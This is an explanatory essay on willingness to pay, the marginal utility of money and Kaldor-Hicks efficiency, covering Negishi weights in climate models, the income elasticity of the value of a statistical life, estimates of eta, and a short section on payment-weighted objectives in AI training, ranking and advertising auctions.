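# Willingness to pay, the marginal utility of money and Kaldor-Hicks efficiency

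## What do willingness to pay, marginal utility and efficiency mean?

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get an outcome. Economists use it to measure how much the outcome matters to that person, and add it up across people to compare the gains and losses from a policy, a product or a public project. Its counterpart is willingness to accept (WTA), the least money a person would take to go without an outcome or to bear a loss. Governments use both in cost-benefit analysis, where officials put a money value on all of a proposal's good and bad effects on people and check whether the total is positive.

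Money is a convenient measure because nobody can observe wellbeing directly, and because one decision often affects people in different ways. A new road may save one household twenty minutes a day and bring another household noise. WTP and WTA express both effects in dollars. The OECD handbook *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* adds a second defence, which is that the method treats individuals' own preferences as the source of value and includes everyone a policy affects. Whether the resulting sum gives each person's interests the same importance depends on what a dollar is worth to each of them.

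### One purchase, two measures

Suppose Ana has $1,000 to spend this month and sees a second-hand bicycle. She would be exactly as well off with the bicycle and $800 as she is now with $1,000 and no bicycle. Her WTP for the bicycle is therefore $200. Economists call this amount the compensating variation, which is the money she would have to give up after the change to return to her original level of wellbeing.

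One can also ask how much cash would do Ana as much good as getting the bicycle for nothing. Say that the answer is $250. This is her WTA, the least she would take to go without the bicycle, and economists call it the equivalent variation. If u stands for her wellbeing, y for her money, and 1 or 0 for having or not having the bicycle, the two definitions are:

u(y − WTP, 1) = u(y, 0)

u(y + WTA, 0) = u(y, 1)

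For a loss, the pairing is reversed. If Ana already owns the bicycle and still has her $1,000, the compensating variation for losing it is the least she would accept in return, and the equivalent variation is the most she would pay to keep it.

| | Ana gains the bicycle | Ana loses the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating variation | WTP to get it: $200 | WTA for its loss: $250 |
| Equivalent variation | WTA to go without it: $250 | WTP to keep it: $200 |

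The two amounts differ because WTP starts from Ana's wellbeing without the bicycle and WTA from her wellbeing with it. Ana also cannot offer more than she has, while her WTA has no upper limit. The OECD handbook points out that WTA can be infinite when no sum of money would make up for the loss.

For small purchases the gap should be trivial. On the assumptions behind Ana's figures, if she would pay $10 for something, her WTA for it is about $10.10. For this reason, most economists used to think the choice between the two measures did not matter in practice. But when researchers began to estimate both, WTA tended to be higher, sometimes much higher. The choice can therefore decide whether a project passes. The OECD handbook bases the choice on rights and treats WTA as the correct measure of loss where the losers have a legitimate right to what they would lose.

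If the seller asks $120, Ana buys the bicycle for $80 less than the most she would have paid. This difference between her WTP and the price is her consumer surplus. The total consumer surplus of all the buyers in a market is the usual money measure of what the market is worth to them.

### Utility and the value of an extra dollar

Utility is a number that economists assign to an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better for a person. What makes an outcome better is open to dispute. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, distinguishes three accounts of wellbeing: getting what one prefers, having good experiences, and possessing certain goods (such as knowledge) whether or not one wants them. Economists mostly adopt the first, under which utility and wellbeing are the same by definition.

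Ordinal utility is only a ranking. If Ana prefers the bicycle to a coat and the coat to an umbrella, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 900, 2 and 1. Cardinal utility also measures the relative sizes of gains. For example, moving from the umbrella to the coat might matter half as much to her as moving from the coat to the bicycle. We can choose the zero point and unit of a cardinal scale freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but those two choices fix every other number on the scale.

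The distinction matters because marginal utility is a cardinal notion. The marginal utility of money is the gain in a person's wellbeing from one more dollar, and a ranking doesn't show the size of gains. Ana's figures follow from a utility of ln y without the bicycle and ln y + ln 1.25 with it, where y is her money and ln is the natural logarithm. On this scale, each further dollar adds less than the one before. A utility of y without the bicycle and 1.25y with it ranks every combination of money and bicycle the same way, and so gives the same WTP of $200 and WTA of $250. But on this second scale, an extra dollar adds as much when she has $10,000 as when she has $1,000.

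We could not tell from any record of Ana's purchases which of the two descriptions is right. More generally, Hammitt notes that if u represents a person's choices, so does any strictly increasing function f of u. The marginal utility of money then becomes f′(u) · u′, with f unknown. He concludes that choices do not reveal marginal utility without strong further assumptions, and he extends the argument to choices between gambles and between present and future spending. Economists have long accepted that comparing utility between two people takes judgment, but fewer notice that comparing the sizes of one person's gains does too.

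With such an assumption in hand, most applied work uses a single family of functions, the isoelastic ones:

u(y) = y^(1−η) / (1−η), and u(y) = ln y when η = 1

Here y is income and η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when income rises by one per cent. Differentiating the utility function gives the marginal utility of money, y^(−η). "Isoelastic" means that this percentage is the same at every income, which is a convenient simplification.

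A doubling of income shows what the parameter does:

- At η = 0, an extra dollar is worth as much to a person after her income doubles as before. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds ten times as much wellbeing as going from $10,000 to $20,000, because it adds ten times as many dollars.
- At η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much after the doubling. The two rises add the same wellbeing.
- At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, and the rise from $100,000 adds only a tenth as much wellbeing as the rise from $10,000.

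When η is above 1, the formula gives negative numbers at every income. This is harmless because only differences in utility are meaningful here. Some writers add a constant so that zero utility has a meaning. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson, in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, set utility to zero at a subsistence income of $1 a day. They also multiply the whole expression by a measure of health, so extra money adds more utility for a healthy person than for a sick one. They write the elasticity as ε and report that estimates for high-income countries often lie between 1 and 2. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials follow when they discount future benefits, writes it as µ and assumes a value of 1.0.

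Much of economic theory makes the simpler assumption that utility is quasi-linear, meaning that a person's total utility is the value of her goods plus the money she has left over. An extra dollar is then worth the same to her however much she has. If Ana's utility were quasi-linear and the bicycle were worth $200 to her, her WTP and WTA would both be $200, and they would stay there if her income doubled (provided she could afford to pay). WTP would then measure the size of her gain directly, without η. For one person making a small purchase, the assumption introduces little error, since spending $10 hardly changes what the next dollar is worth to her. Adding up WTP across people with very different incomes and calling the total their welfare requires a much stronger assumption, because it also treats a dollar as worth the same to each of them.

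### Efficiency and social welfare

Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as $90 for the bicycle. A sale at $120 leaves Ana $80 better off and the seller $30 better off. If it affects nobody else, it is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Economists call a situation Pareto efficient when no such change is possible.

Few public decisions meet such a strict condition, since a road that helps thousands of drivers will still damage someone's garden. Practical analysis therefore relies on the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Economists who call a policy efficient often mean it in this weaker sense, which doesn't require that the losers receive anything.

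Cost-benefit analysis turns the test into a procedure. According to the OECD handbook, the analyst lists the options, decides whose gains and losses count (usually those of a country's residents), values the effects by WTP and WTA, gives later effects less weight than earlier ones, and recommends a project if the total is above zero. Conventionally, every dollar of benefit gets the same weight, whoever receives it. *Benefit–cost analysis and distributional weights*, an overview with a focus on environmental policy, therefore describes the method as insensitive to distribution.

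A social welfare function is based on wellbeing instead of money. It ranks outcomes by combining the wellbeing of everyone affected. The utilitarian function adds up each person's wellbeing. The prioritarian function first applies a transformation that rises more and more slowly as wellbeing increases, then adds up the results, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If two people have wellbeing of 4 and 9, and the transformation is the square root, one more unit of wellbeing raises the prioritarian total by about 0.24 when it goes to the first person and about 0.16 when it goes to the second. The utilitarian total rises by 1 in either case, so a utilitarian is indifferent about who receives the extra unit.

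The utilitarian still cares who gets a dollar, however. If marginal utility falls with income, and people are otherwise alike, a dollar adds more wellbeing when it goes to the poorer person, so the utilitarian favours giving it to her even without any special concern for equality. The prioritarian agrees, and also gives more weight to gains in wellbeing that go to people who are worse off. Both social welfare functions require information that people's choices do not provide. Hammitt notes that the utilitarian has to compare the sizes of different people's gains, and that the prioritarian also has to compare their levels of wellbeing.

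### Targets weighted by payment

Adding up WTP gives a total in dollars, which matches the utilitarian sum of wellbeing only where a dollar adds about as much to one person's wellbeing as to another's. Ferranna and colleagues observe that people's budgets limit what they would pay, which leads to larger values for wealthier people. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, treat this effect as a bias in WTP and propose "utility-weights" to correct it. The questions are how large the bias is, whether the Kaldor-Hicks test gives a good reason to accept it, and whether weights can remove it.

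The same question applies to an AI system with a payment-weighted target, meaning an objective that weights each person's preferences in proportion to the money they pay or would pay. Such a target can enter the system at several points.

Money can enter a language model's training through the labels. Developers commonly fine-tune models on ordinal human judgments of which of two responses is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that one cannot tell from such data whether correcting a dangerous medical error matters more than polishing a sentence, since each counts as one win. They asked labelers how much they would pay to get the better response, collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, and trained models to reproduce the amounts. The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum assume quasi-linear utility throughout, but their method falls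 short of a full payment-weighted target in two ways. They rescale each labeler's amounts by their spread, so that a labeler who consistently names large sums does not dominate, and they interpret the result as the developer's own preference, not as a total over many people.

Companies can also use revenue to decide which version of a product to keep. *PageLLM* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to arrange the results page of a shopping site. In a live test with over 10 million users, the main revenue measure, the total value of goods sold, rose by 0.44 per cent. A customer who spends ten times as much as another contributes ten times as much to that total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) reports that when engineers at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, rewarded an ad-ranking system for estimated revenue alone,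 revenue rose, generally at the expense of user engagement. Revenue can also have a less direct influence. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* attributes the company's growth to a "flywheel" of computing power, research, products and monetization, in which adoption of the products drives revenue.

Bids are the most literal form of willingness to pay. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) designs an advertising auction in which each advertiser submits a bid and supplies its own language model. The auction blends the models' predictions for each next word or word fragment. With two advertisers, each one's weight in the blend is its bid divided by the sum of both bids, so a bid of $3 against $1 buys three quarters of the influence. *LLM-Auction* (2025) uses bids in training to teach a model to prefer responses that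 balance value to advertisers against user experience. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) lets bids influence a response segment by segment while trying to preserve its quality.

Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, propose that users should bid for a place near the front of the queue when a model has more requests than it can serve at once. They assume quasi-linear utility and define welfare as the sum of what users would pay for their places. The economically efficient schedule, in their terms, is the one with the highest welfare among those that keep the servers running efficiently. Most major providers already sell priority more coarsely, through two or three service tiers at fixed prices.

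## Why does willingness to pay overstate what is at stake for richer people?

Spending another hundred dollars is a small sacrifice for a person with plenty of money. She will therefore offer more than a poorer person would for something that matters equally to both of them, and an economist who adds up willingness to pay will record her gain as larger. The size of this error depends on how far apart their incomes are and how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises.

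### From dollars back to utility

Suppose a project would raise a person's utility by a small amount g. Her WTP is the payment that would exactly cancel this gain:

u(y) − u(y − WTP) = g

If the payment is small compared with her income y, each dollar of it costs her about u′(y), the marginal utility of money. The whole payment then costs her about u′(y) × WTP, and setting this equal to g gives:

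WTP ≈ g / u′(y)

With an isoelastic utility function, u′(y) is y^(−η), and dividing by y^(−η) is the same as multiplying by y^η. If everyone has the same utility function, the total for all the people affected is therefore:

sum of WTP ≈ sum of (y^η × g)

A utilitarian would add up the gains g. Adding up WTP instead multiplies each person's gain by y^η, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to a richer person.

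Suppose Clara earns $200,000 a year, Ben earns $20,000, and both have logarithmic utility (η = 1). Their town can afford one of two footbridges. The bridge near Clara would raise her utility by 0.001, as much as a 0.1 per cent rise in income would, so she would pay about $200 for it. The bridge near Ben would raise his utility by 0.005, as much as a 0.5 per cent rise in income would, so he would pay about $100. Ben's bridge would do five times as much good, but a town that chooses by WTP would build Clara's. Ben would have to gain more than ten times as much utility as Clara for the town to build his instead.

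Clara's income is ten times Ben's. For other values of η, her WTP for an equal gain in utility is 10^η times his, or about 20 times at η = 1.3 and about 32 times at η = 1.5. The table gives the WTP ratio for other gaps in income.

| Richer person's income as a multiple of the poorer person's | Ratio of WTP at η = 1 | At η = 1.3 | At η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
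| 10 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

The general result, that a sum of WTP weights each person's utility by 1/u′, does not depend on the isoelastic formula. Nyborg, in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making*, derives it for any utility function, as long as the project is small. If a person has to pay a cost C towards the project, her utility changes by:

u′ × (WTP − C)

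When we rank projects for one person, we can ignore u′, the marginal utility of money, because it is the same for every project. Nyborg compares it to an exchange rate. She can compare the prices of two computers in Norway without knowing what a krone is worth in dollars, but she needs the exchange rate to compare a Norwegian price with an American one. Similarly, if somebody offers very little for a clearer lake, we can't tell from the offer alone whether they don't care about the lake or badly need the money for something else.

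Nyborg then asks what a person would have to believe in order to treat the unweighted total as a measure of social welfare. He would have to give each person's utility an importance of 1/u′, and so care less about people the more an extra dollar means to them. This contradicts the common belief that cost-benefit analysis is an application of utilitarianism. Some textbooks avoid the problem by assuming that the government has already made the distribution of income optimal. Nyborg replies that this only restates the weights, because a government that is content to leave a dollar worth more to Ben than to Clara must value Clara's utility more highly. (Her reply is less convincing if the government stopped redistributing because further transfers would be wasteful.)

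She also shows how the weights can determine the outcome of a case that seems unrelated to income. A government must run a power line through one of two recreation areas. The areas have the same number of users, with the same tastes, and the line would do the same damage to either. The users of area A are richer, though the government doesn't know this. A survey correctly finds that they would pay more to protect their area, so the line goes through area B. If the government later needs a site for hazardous waste, the same calculation would put it in area B too. The users of area B would then lose both times, although defenders of unweighted sums sometimes argue that losses even out because winners and losers change places from one project to the next.

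### Negishi weights

The weight 1/u′ also appears in the theory of markets. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that maximising a weighted sum of everybody's utility, with the right weights, gives the outcome of a competitive market. A planner who maximised this sum with equal weights would move money from Clara to Ben until an extra dollar added the same utility for both. A market makes no such transfers, so the right weights must lead the planner to leave the market's distribution alone. She will do so only if a dollar adds as much to the weighted sum in Clara's hands as in Ben's, which requires a weight of 1/u′ for each of them.

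Economists call these Negishi weights. Bressler and Heal (2022) show in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* that adding up willingness to pay is equivalent to adding up utility with Negishi weights. The weights cancel the curvature of the utility function, leaving everyone's total consumption in dollars.

Climate economists brought Negishi weights into practical use in integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. Many of these models search for the path of emissions that gives the highest total welfare. If a model divides the world into regions and assumes that marginal utility falls with consumption, equal weights produce a solution with vast transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Negishi weights remove those transfers. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, quotes one group of modellers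 who feared that climate change would otherwise be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". According to Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, the builders of RICE, one of the best-known regional models, also wanted a single carbon price for the whole world, which reduces emissions at the lowest cost in dollars.

Stanton objects that these models treat wellbeing as more valuable in richer regions, and that hardly any of their users know it. She also finds the models inconsistent, because they assume that a dollar will matter less to future generations, who will be richer, but cancel the same effect when comparing rich and poor regions in the same period. The assumption about future generations makes spending on the climate today look less worthwhile. Even Alan Manne, a supporter of the method, described the weights as each region's "dollar voting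 rights".

The usual defence is that the weighted sum only computes what markets would do. Lang quotes William Nordhaus, who created RICE, as saying that where the distribution of resources is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling normative force. This defence is fair for a forecast, but it gives no reason to call the resulting carbon price the best one. Another defence is that large transfers between countries are politically impossible. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Stanton's paper, answers that a good policy gives equal weight to its effects on each person's utility even if no redistribution is possible.

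Lang ran RICE with both sets of weights, ruling out transfers in each case. With equal weights, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 was about 15 per cent higher than with Negishi weights. When he let prices differ between regions, they rose in rich countries and fell in poor ones, and total emissions were 21 per cent lower than with Negishi weights. The main reason is that Africa, the poorest region, has the highest marginal damages from warming and the fastest-growing population, and Negishi weights count its losses least. The uniform price does not rise further partly because African countries must pay it too, and equal weights also count that cost more heavily.

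Lang proves that switching from Negishi weights to equal weights raises the uniform price only if poorer countries would prefer a higher price than richer countries would. He also finds that, under simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights work like "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights roughly like "one person, one vote".

In *Coase Meets Negishi*, Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) offer another way to choose between sets of weights, showing that different property rights, from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution, can justify different weights. They also find that Negishi weights, which are supposed to separate climate policy from global inequality, don't identify a single efficient outcome, because climate change and climate policies affect the distribution of wealth.

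### What people pay to avoid a risk of death

Much of the evidence on how WTP rises with income concerns small risks of death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people would pay for a small reduction in this risk, scaled up to one death. Bressler and Heal report that an American with an average income would pay about $1,100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay about $11 million to prevent one expected death, so that is the VSL. The VSL's income elasticity is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by one per cent.

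For comparisons between countries, the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) seems to be about 1. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. Its elasticities range from 0.5 to 1.5, and most are at or slightly above 1. Among richer populations, the figure is often lower. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018), which uses surveys that ask people directly what they would pay, puts it at about 0.55 for more affluent countries and 1.0 for poorer ones. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* recommends using 1 and checking the results with 0.5 for high-income countries and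 1.5 for the rest.

These differences matter a great deal when analysts use an American value to estimate one for a poor country. US agencies have typically assumed an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6 when adjusting the VSL for income growth over time. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, accept that research supports this range but call it "nonsensical" for populations with much lower incomes. Suppose someone with an income of $50,000 a year would pay $1,000, or 2 per cent of her income, to lower her risk of death by 1 in 10,000. At an elasticity of 0.5, someone with an income of $500 a year would pay $100 for the same reduction, which is a fifth of his income. At an elasticity of 1, he would pay $10, which is again 2 per cent.

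Viscusi and Masterman's averages run from $107,000 in low-income countries to $6.4 million in high-income ones, a ratio of about 60. A much smaller ratio caused a diplomatic row in 1995, when, as Bressler and Heal recount, a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in developed countries at ten times those in developing countries. India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory", and the negotiated summary implicitly rejected it. A ratio of ten was modest as a description of what people in different countries would pay, but the delegates objected to its use as a measure of how much their citizens' deaths mattered.

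### Why the measured elasticity can be lower than η

Bressler and Heal treat an elasticity equal to η as the standard case. A person's VSL then rises with income exactly as fast as the value of a dollar falls, so people with different incomes value their lives equally in units of utility. But the American elasticities are well below the usual estimates of η. The formula for WTP shows what could produce such a gap. Since WTP is g divided by u′:

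income elasticity of WTP = η + income elasticity of g

The last term is the percentage change in the utility gain when income rises by one per cent. An elasticity below η implies that richer people gain less utility from the good. This is plausible for a bus route or a public clinic, since richer people have cars and private doctors.

It is harder to believe that richer people have less at stake when the good is survival. In the simplest model, a person who dies loses the utility of being alive, which rises with income, so the income elasticity of the VSL should be higher than η. With logarithmic utility, set to zero at an income of $1 a day, the elasticity would be about 1.2 at an income of $50,000 a year and about 1.6 at $2,000. The model correctly predicts a higher elasticity among poorer people, but it does not explain a figure of 0.6 in the United States. Leaving wealth to heirs reduces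 the utility lost by dying, and richer people have more to leave, but the effect would have to be large to close the gap.

Poor measurement of income may explain part of the difference. People presumably decide how much to spend on safety based on what they expect to earn over many years, but a survey may record only one year's income. Random errors in measured income make WTP appear less dependent on income than it is. The OECD notes that the original studies seldom report their participants' average income, so its analysts use GDP per head instead. It also notes that incomes vary little among high-income countries.

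The low figure could also mean that η itself is no higher than about 0.6 among affluent Americans. A tenfold gap in income would then multiply WTP for an equal gain by at most four. That would make unweighted sums of WTP much easier to defend, but it conflicts with the estimates of η above 1 from other kinds of evidence. If richer people instead gain less utility from the good, the low elasticity does not justify adding up WTP. The total still multiplies each unit of their utility by y^η, and the elasticity is low only because they gain fewer units.

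### Similar incomes, and one's own money

The weights hardly differ among people with similar incomes. At η = 1.3, a 10 per cent gap in income distorts the comparison by about 13 per cent, which would rarely change a decision. Weighting would also rarely change a decision if each option affects a similar mix of rich and poor people in similar ways, since the weights then affect both options about equally.

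There is also no bias when a person decides how to spend her own money. In Nyborg's formula, the change in utility is u′ × (WTP − C). Since u′ is always positive, she gains whenever her WTP exceeds the cost. If Ben would pay $100 for a safer car and the improvement costs $150, he is better off without the improvement, however much a richer buyer would offer. Bressler and Heal credit the legal scholar Cass Sunstein with the policy version of this argument, that a government should not make people pay $70 to remove a risk when they would pay at most $50.

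They illustrate this with an aid organisation that wants to build roads in the Congo but values traffic deaths there at the German VSL, 87 times the Congolese one. It would probably never build a road, and the Congolese would lose benefits that they themselves consider worth the risk. But an organisation that can spend its money on health anywhere in the world would spend it in rich countries if it went by local WTP.

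Bar-Gill, in *Willingness to Pay*, builds a general account around this distinction between policies that the affected people pay for and policies that somebody else pays for. He treats WTP as evidence about utility, and measures how informative it is by how much more utility the rejected policy could produce than the one chosen on the basis of WTP. If WTP were a perfect guide, the rejected policy could never produce more. The larger the possible difference, the less informative WTP is.

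Bar-Gill first considers policies funded by general taxes, such as better schools. He assumes logarithmic utility and compares an American with about $170,000 in wealth (the 60th percentile) to one with about $50,000 (the 40th). For small benefits, ranking policies by WTP can put the richer person's policy ahead even when the poorer person's would produce 3.4 times as much utility. This is the ratio of their wealth, as the weight y^η implies when η is 1. For very large benefits, the figure rises to nearly 17. Between the 70th percentile (about $280,000) and the 30th (about $19,000), it is about 14 for small benefits and 200 for very large ones.

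The distortion grows with the size of the benefit because a poor person soon runs out of money to offer. Once he is willing to give up everything above bare subsistence, his WTP cannot rise, however much more he stands to gain. But the figure of 200 is an extreme case, because it applies to a benefit worth twice the difference in utility between subsistence and median wealth, and few policies do that much for anyone. Bar-Gill also compares wealth, which makes the gaps look larger than comparing incomes would, since someone with $19,000 in savings may also have a steady salary.

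Agencies can reduce the distortion by using one average WTP for everyone, as US regulators do for the risk of death. This works when taxpayers bear the cost and everyone values the benefit about equally. For travel time, however, Bar-Gill notes that the US Department of Transportation puts a higher value on an hour saved for air and high-speed rail passengers than for bus passengers, explicitly because they are richer. Where general taxes pay for the improvements, this steers public money towards richer travellers.

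When the people affected bear the cost themselves, average WTP is a worse guide than individual WTP. Suppose richer drivers would pay $340 for a safety feature and poorer drivers $100, so that the average is $220. If the feature costs $200, a regulator who uses the average will require it in every car, leaving each poorer driver $100 worse off by their own reckoning. Individual WTP avoids this mistake, and Bar-Gill recommends it in such cases as a measure of what people want. But he points out that using it can still widen the gap in wealth, because it can justify expensive improvements for the rich that it would not justify for the poor. If policies chosen by WTP make wealth more unequal, WTP will become an even less accurate measure of utility.

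Even when people pay for their own benefits, WTP shows only whether each person gains, not whose gain is larger. Suppose one new rule would give Clara something worth $60 more than she pays for it, and another would give Ben something worth $20 more than he pays. If the regulator has time for only one rule and chooses by dollar surplus, it will choose Clara's, although with logarithmic utility Ben would gain more (0.001, compared with 0.0003 for Clara).

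## How fast does the value of an extra dollar fall as income rises?

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the benefit of a small gain in money is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. This makes utility logarithmic, with η equal to 1. Bernoulli wanted to explain why nobody would pay much for a gamble in which the prize doubles each time a coin lands tails and the player collects it at the first heads. The average prize is infinite, but if each doubling adds the same amount of utility, the average utility is small. In 1920 the economist Hugh Dalton also used a value of 1 in his work on measuring inequality, and like Bernoulli he assumed the value without measuring it.

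Economists now estimate η from what people report about their lives, and from how they insure themselves, save and set taxes. Each method needs a hard-to-check assumption to turn the data into a value of η.

### Reported wellbeing

The most direct method is to ask people how happy or satisfied they are and see how the answers vary with income. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell did this with six large surveys in *The marginal utility of income* (2006). They kept only people aged 30 to 55, whose income in one year is a fair guide to their usual income, and allowed for differences in age, sex, education, marriage and employment. They then found the value of η in the isoelastic formula that best fitted the answers. In the 2007 version, which covers more than 50 countries, they report values between 1.19 and 1.34 for the separate surveys and 1.26 for the surveys combined.

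This method assumes everyone uses the scale the same way, and that a step from 4 to 5 is as large a gain in wellbeing as a step from 8 to 9. Some evidence casts doubt on the second assumption. When psychologists asked people to rate the length of noises from 1 to 7, the ratings for longer noises bunched together. Layard and colleagues found signs of similar bunching in a German survey, where answers near the top of the scale varied less around their predicted values. If feelings fluctuate equally at every level, each point near the top must cover a wider range of feeling.

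Correcting for this lowers the estimate only slightly, to 1.24. In the German data, a person's income would have to roughly quadruple to raise her answer by one point out of ten, so rich and poor people mostly answer from the same part of the scale.

A larger set of American data suggests a value near 1. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why income inequality in America is hurting collective happiness*, Matthew Killingsworth collected 1.7 million reports from over 33,000 workers about how they felt at the moment they were asked. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, from $10,000 a year to over $500,000.

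If the value of a dollar falls with income, unequal countries should also have lower average wellbeing than equal countries with the same average income. *Inequality and Social Rank* notes that studies have often failed to find this. That is only weak evidence against a falling value of money, because the predicted difference is small. If utility is logarithmic, the German figures imply that average wellbeing would be only about 0.15 points out of ten lower in a very unequal country (with a Gini coefficient of 0.45) than in a fairly equal one (0.30).

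### An experiment with cash

Surveys don't establish whether money makes people happier or happier people earn more. Following the same people over time helps, but random assignment is better. Layard and colleagues got similar results when they followed people over time. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) describes an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave 200 people $10,000 each, and the researchers compared them with a control group that received nothing. The recipients came from Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and four richer countries, which Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* lists as Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. They had three months to spend the money and reported on their happiness again three months later, according to Newser's *Unusual Experiment Suggests Money Can Buy Happiness* (2022).

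People in the poorer countries gained three times as much happiness as people in the richer ones. Those with an income of $10,000 gained twice as much as those with $100,000, and Dwyer and Dunn detected a benefit at household incomes of up to $123,000.

This is good evidence that marginal utility falls, but it suggests a slower fall than the surveys do. If the value of a small gift halves when income rises tenfold, then 10^η = 2 and η is about 0.3. Ten thousand dollars is a large gift for someone who earns $10,000 a year, but allowing for this raises η only to about 0.35 if we assume the money is spent over a year, and to just under 0.5 if we assume it is spent over three months. If η were 1 and the money were spent over a year, the poorer recipients should have gained about seven times as much as the richer ones.

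This figure is tentative. Two hundred recipients are too few to show precisely how the benefit varies with income, and they were all English-speaking Twitter users, mostly well educated. Some of the happiness may also have come from the surprise of winning, which rich and poor people could enjoy about equally.

The experiment has the same problem with scales as the surveys. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), commenting on it in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, point out that a graph of income against reported happiness combines two relationships, one between money and feelings and one between feelings and answers. If money added to happiness at a constant rate but people were reluctant to give themselves a 9 or a 10, the graph would still flatten at the top, and we would wrongly conclude that marginal utility falls. If instead the lowest scores cover a wider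 range of feeling than the highest, the true η is larger than the graph suggests. Kaiser and Oswald think the experiment's conclusion is probably right, but call the problem "so far unsolved".

### Risk, saving and food

Other methods look at what people do with their money instead of using questionnaires. Imagine a job that will pay either $50,000 or $100,000 a year, with equal probability. The average is $75,000, but a person with η = 1 would accept a guaranteed salary of as little as $70,700 instead, and a person with η = 2 would accept as little as $66,700. The faster marginal utility falls, the more the possible loss outweighs the possible gain. This assumes that people maximise expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

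Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, apply the idea to insurance. Insurers charge more in premiums than they pay out in claims. If λ is this extra charge as a fraction of claims, the share of their wealth that people insure is:

share insured = 1 − λ/η

With an extra charge of 50 per cent, a person with η = 1 would insure half her wealth, and a person with η = 2 would insure three quarters. Groom and Maddison estimate η at 2.19 from British data on wealth, premiums and claims. But many other things affect how much insurance people buy, such as how well they understand the contract. Other evidence on risk also gives very different values of η. Groom and Maddison cite a survey with hypothetical choices in which the median was between 3 and 5. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, describe a climate model in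 which η must be 7.3 to match the returns on financial markets.

Saving provides a third kind of evidence. A higher interest rate rewards people who postpone spending. If an extra dollar loses value quickly as spending rises, they will not want to have much less now and much more later, so they will respond only weakly. In the standard model:

growth of spending ≈ (interest rate − rate of impatience) / η

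Groom and Maddison used quarterly British figures from 1975 to 2011. When the real interest rate was one percentage point higher, spending per person grew about 0.63 points faster. Dividing 1 by this number gives an η of 1.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.99). They assume that a country's total spending behaves like one household's, and that households can borrow and lend freely at the going rate, though many cannot.

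An older method compares how demand for food responds to income and to prices. It works only if the pleasure of eating does not depend on what else a person buys. Groom and Maddison estimated 3.57 this way, but with a standard error of 2.19, the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use.

### Taxes and equal sacrifice

The tax system shows what a society has decided, through its politics, about the value of money to rich and poor people. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that equal taxation means equal sacrifice. If the tax on an income y is T, and everyone gives up the same amount of utility k, then:

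u(y) − u(y − T) = k

With isoelastic utility, differentiating this equation gives:

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

The marginal rate is the share of the next pound of income paid in tax, and the average rate is the share of total income paid in tax. Under a flat tax, the two rates are equal and η is 1, because with logarithmic utility, people who lose the same percentage of their income lose the same amount of utility. If someone pays 20 per cent of her income in tax and 30 per cent on the next pound, η is about 1.6.

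Groom and Maddison calculated both rates for British incomes from just above the tax-free allowance to £1.94 million, using tax years from 2000 to 2010. They estimate η at 1.52 when they weight each income band by its number of taxpayers, and at 1.27 when they don't. Data for a worker on an average wage go back to 1948 and give a similar result, though the implied η fell considerably just after the Second World War. This fall more likely reflects a change in the government's views on taxation than a change in the value of an extra pound to people, which is unlikely to have shifted so quickly.

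Governments also set taxes to raise revenue, to preserve the incentive to work and to please voters. If taxes had no effect on work, a utilitarian would minimise the total sacrifice by taking money only from the richest, rather than imposing an equal sacrifice on everyone. Hammitt adds that even if a tax schedule does reflect a social welfare function, it may combine falling marginal utility with an extra concern for people who are badly off. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, measure the two separately.

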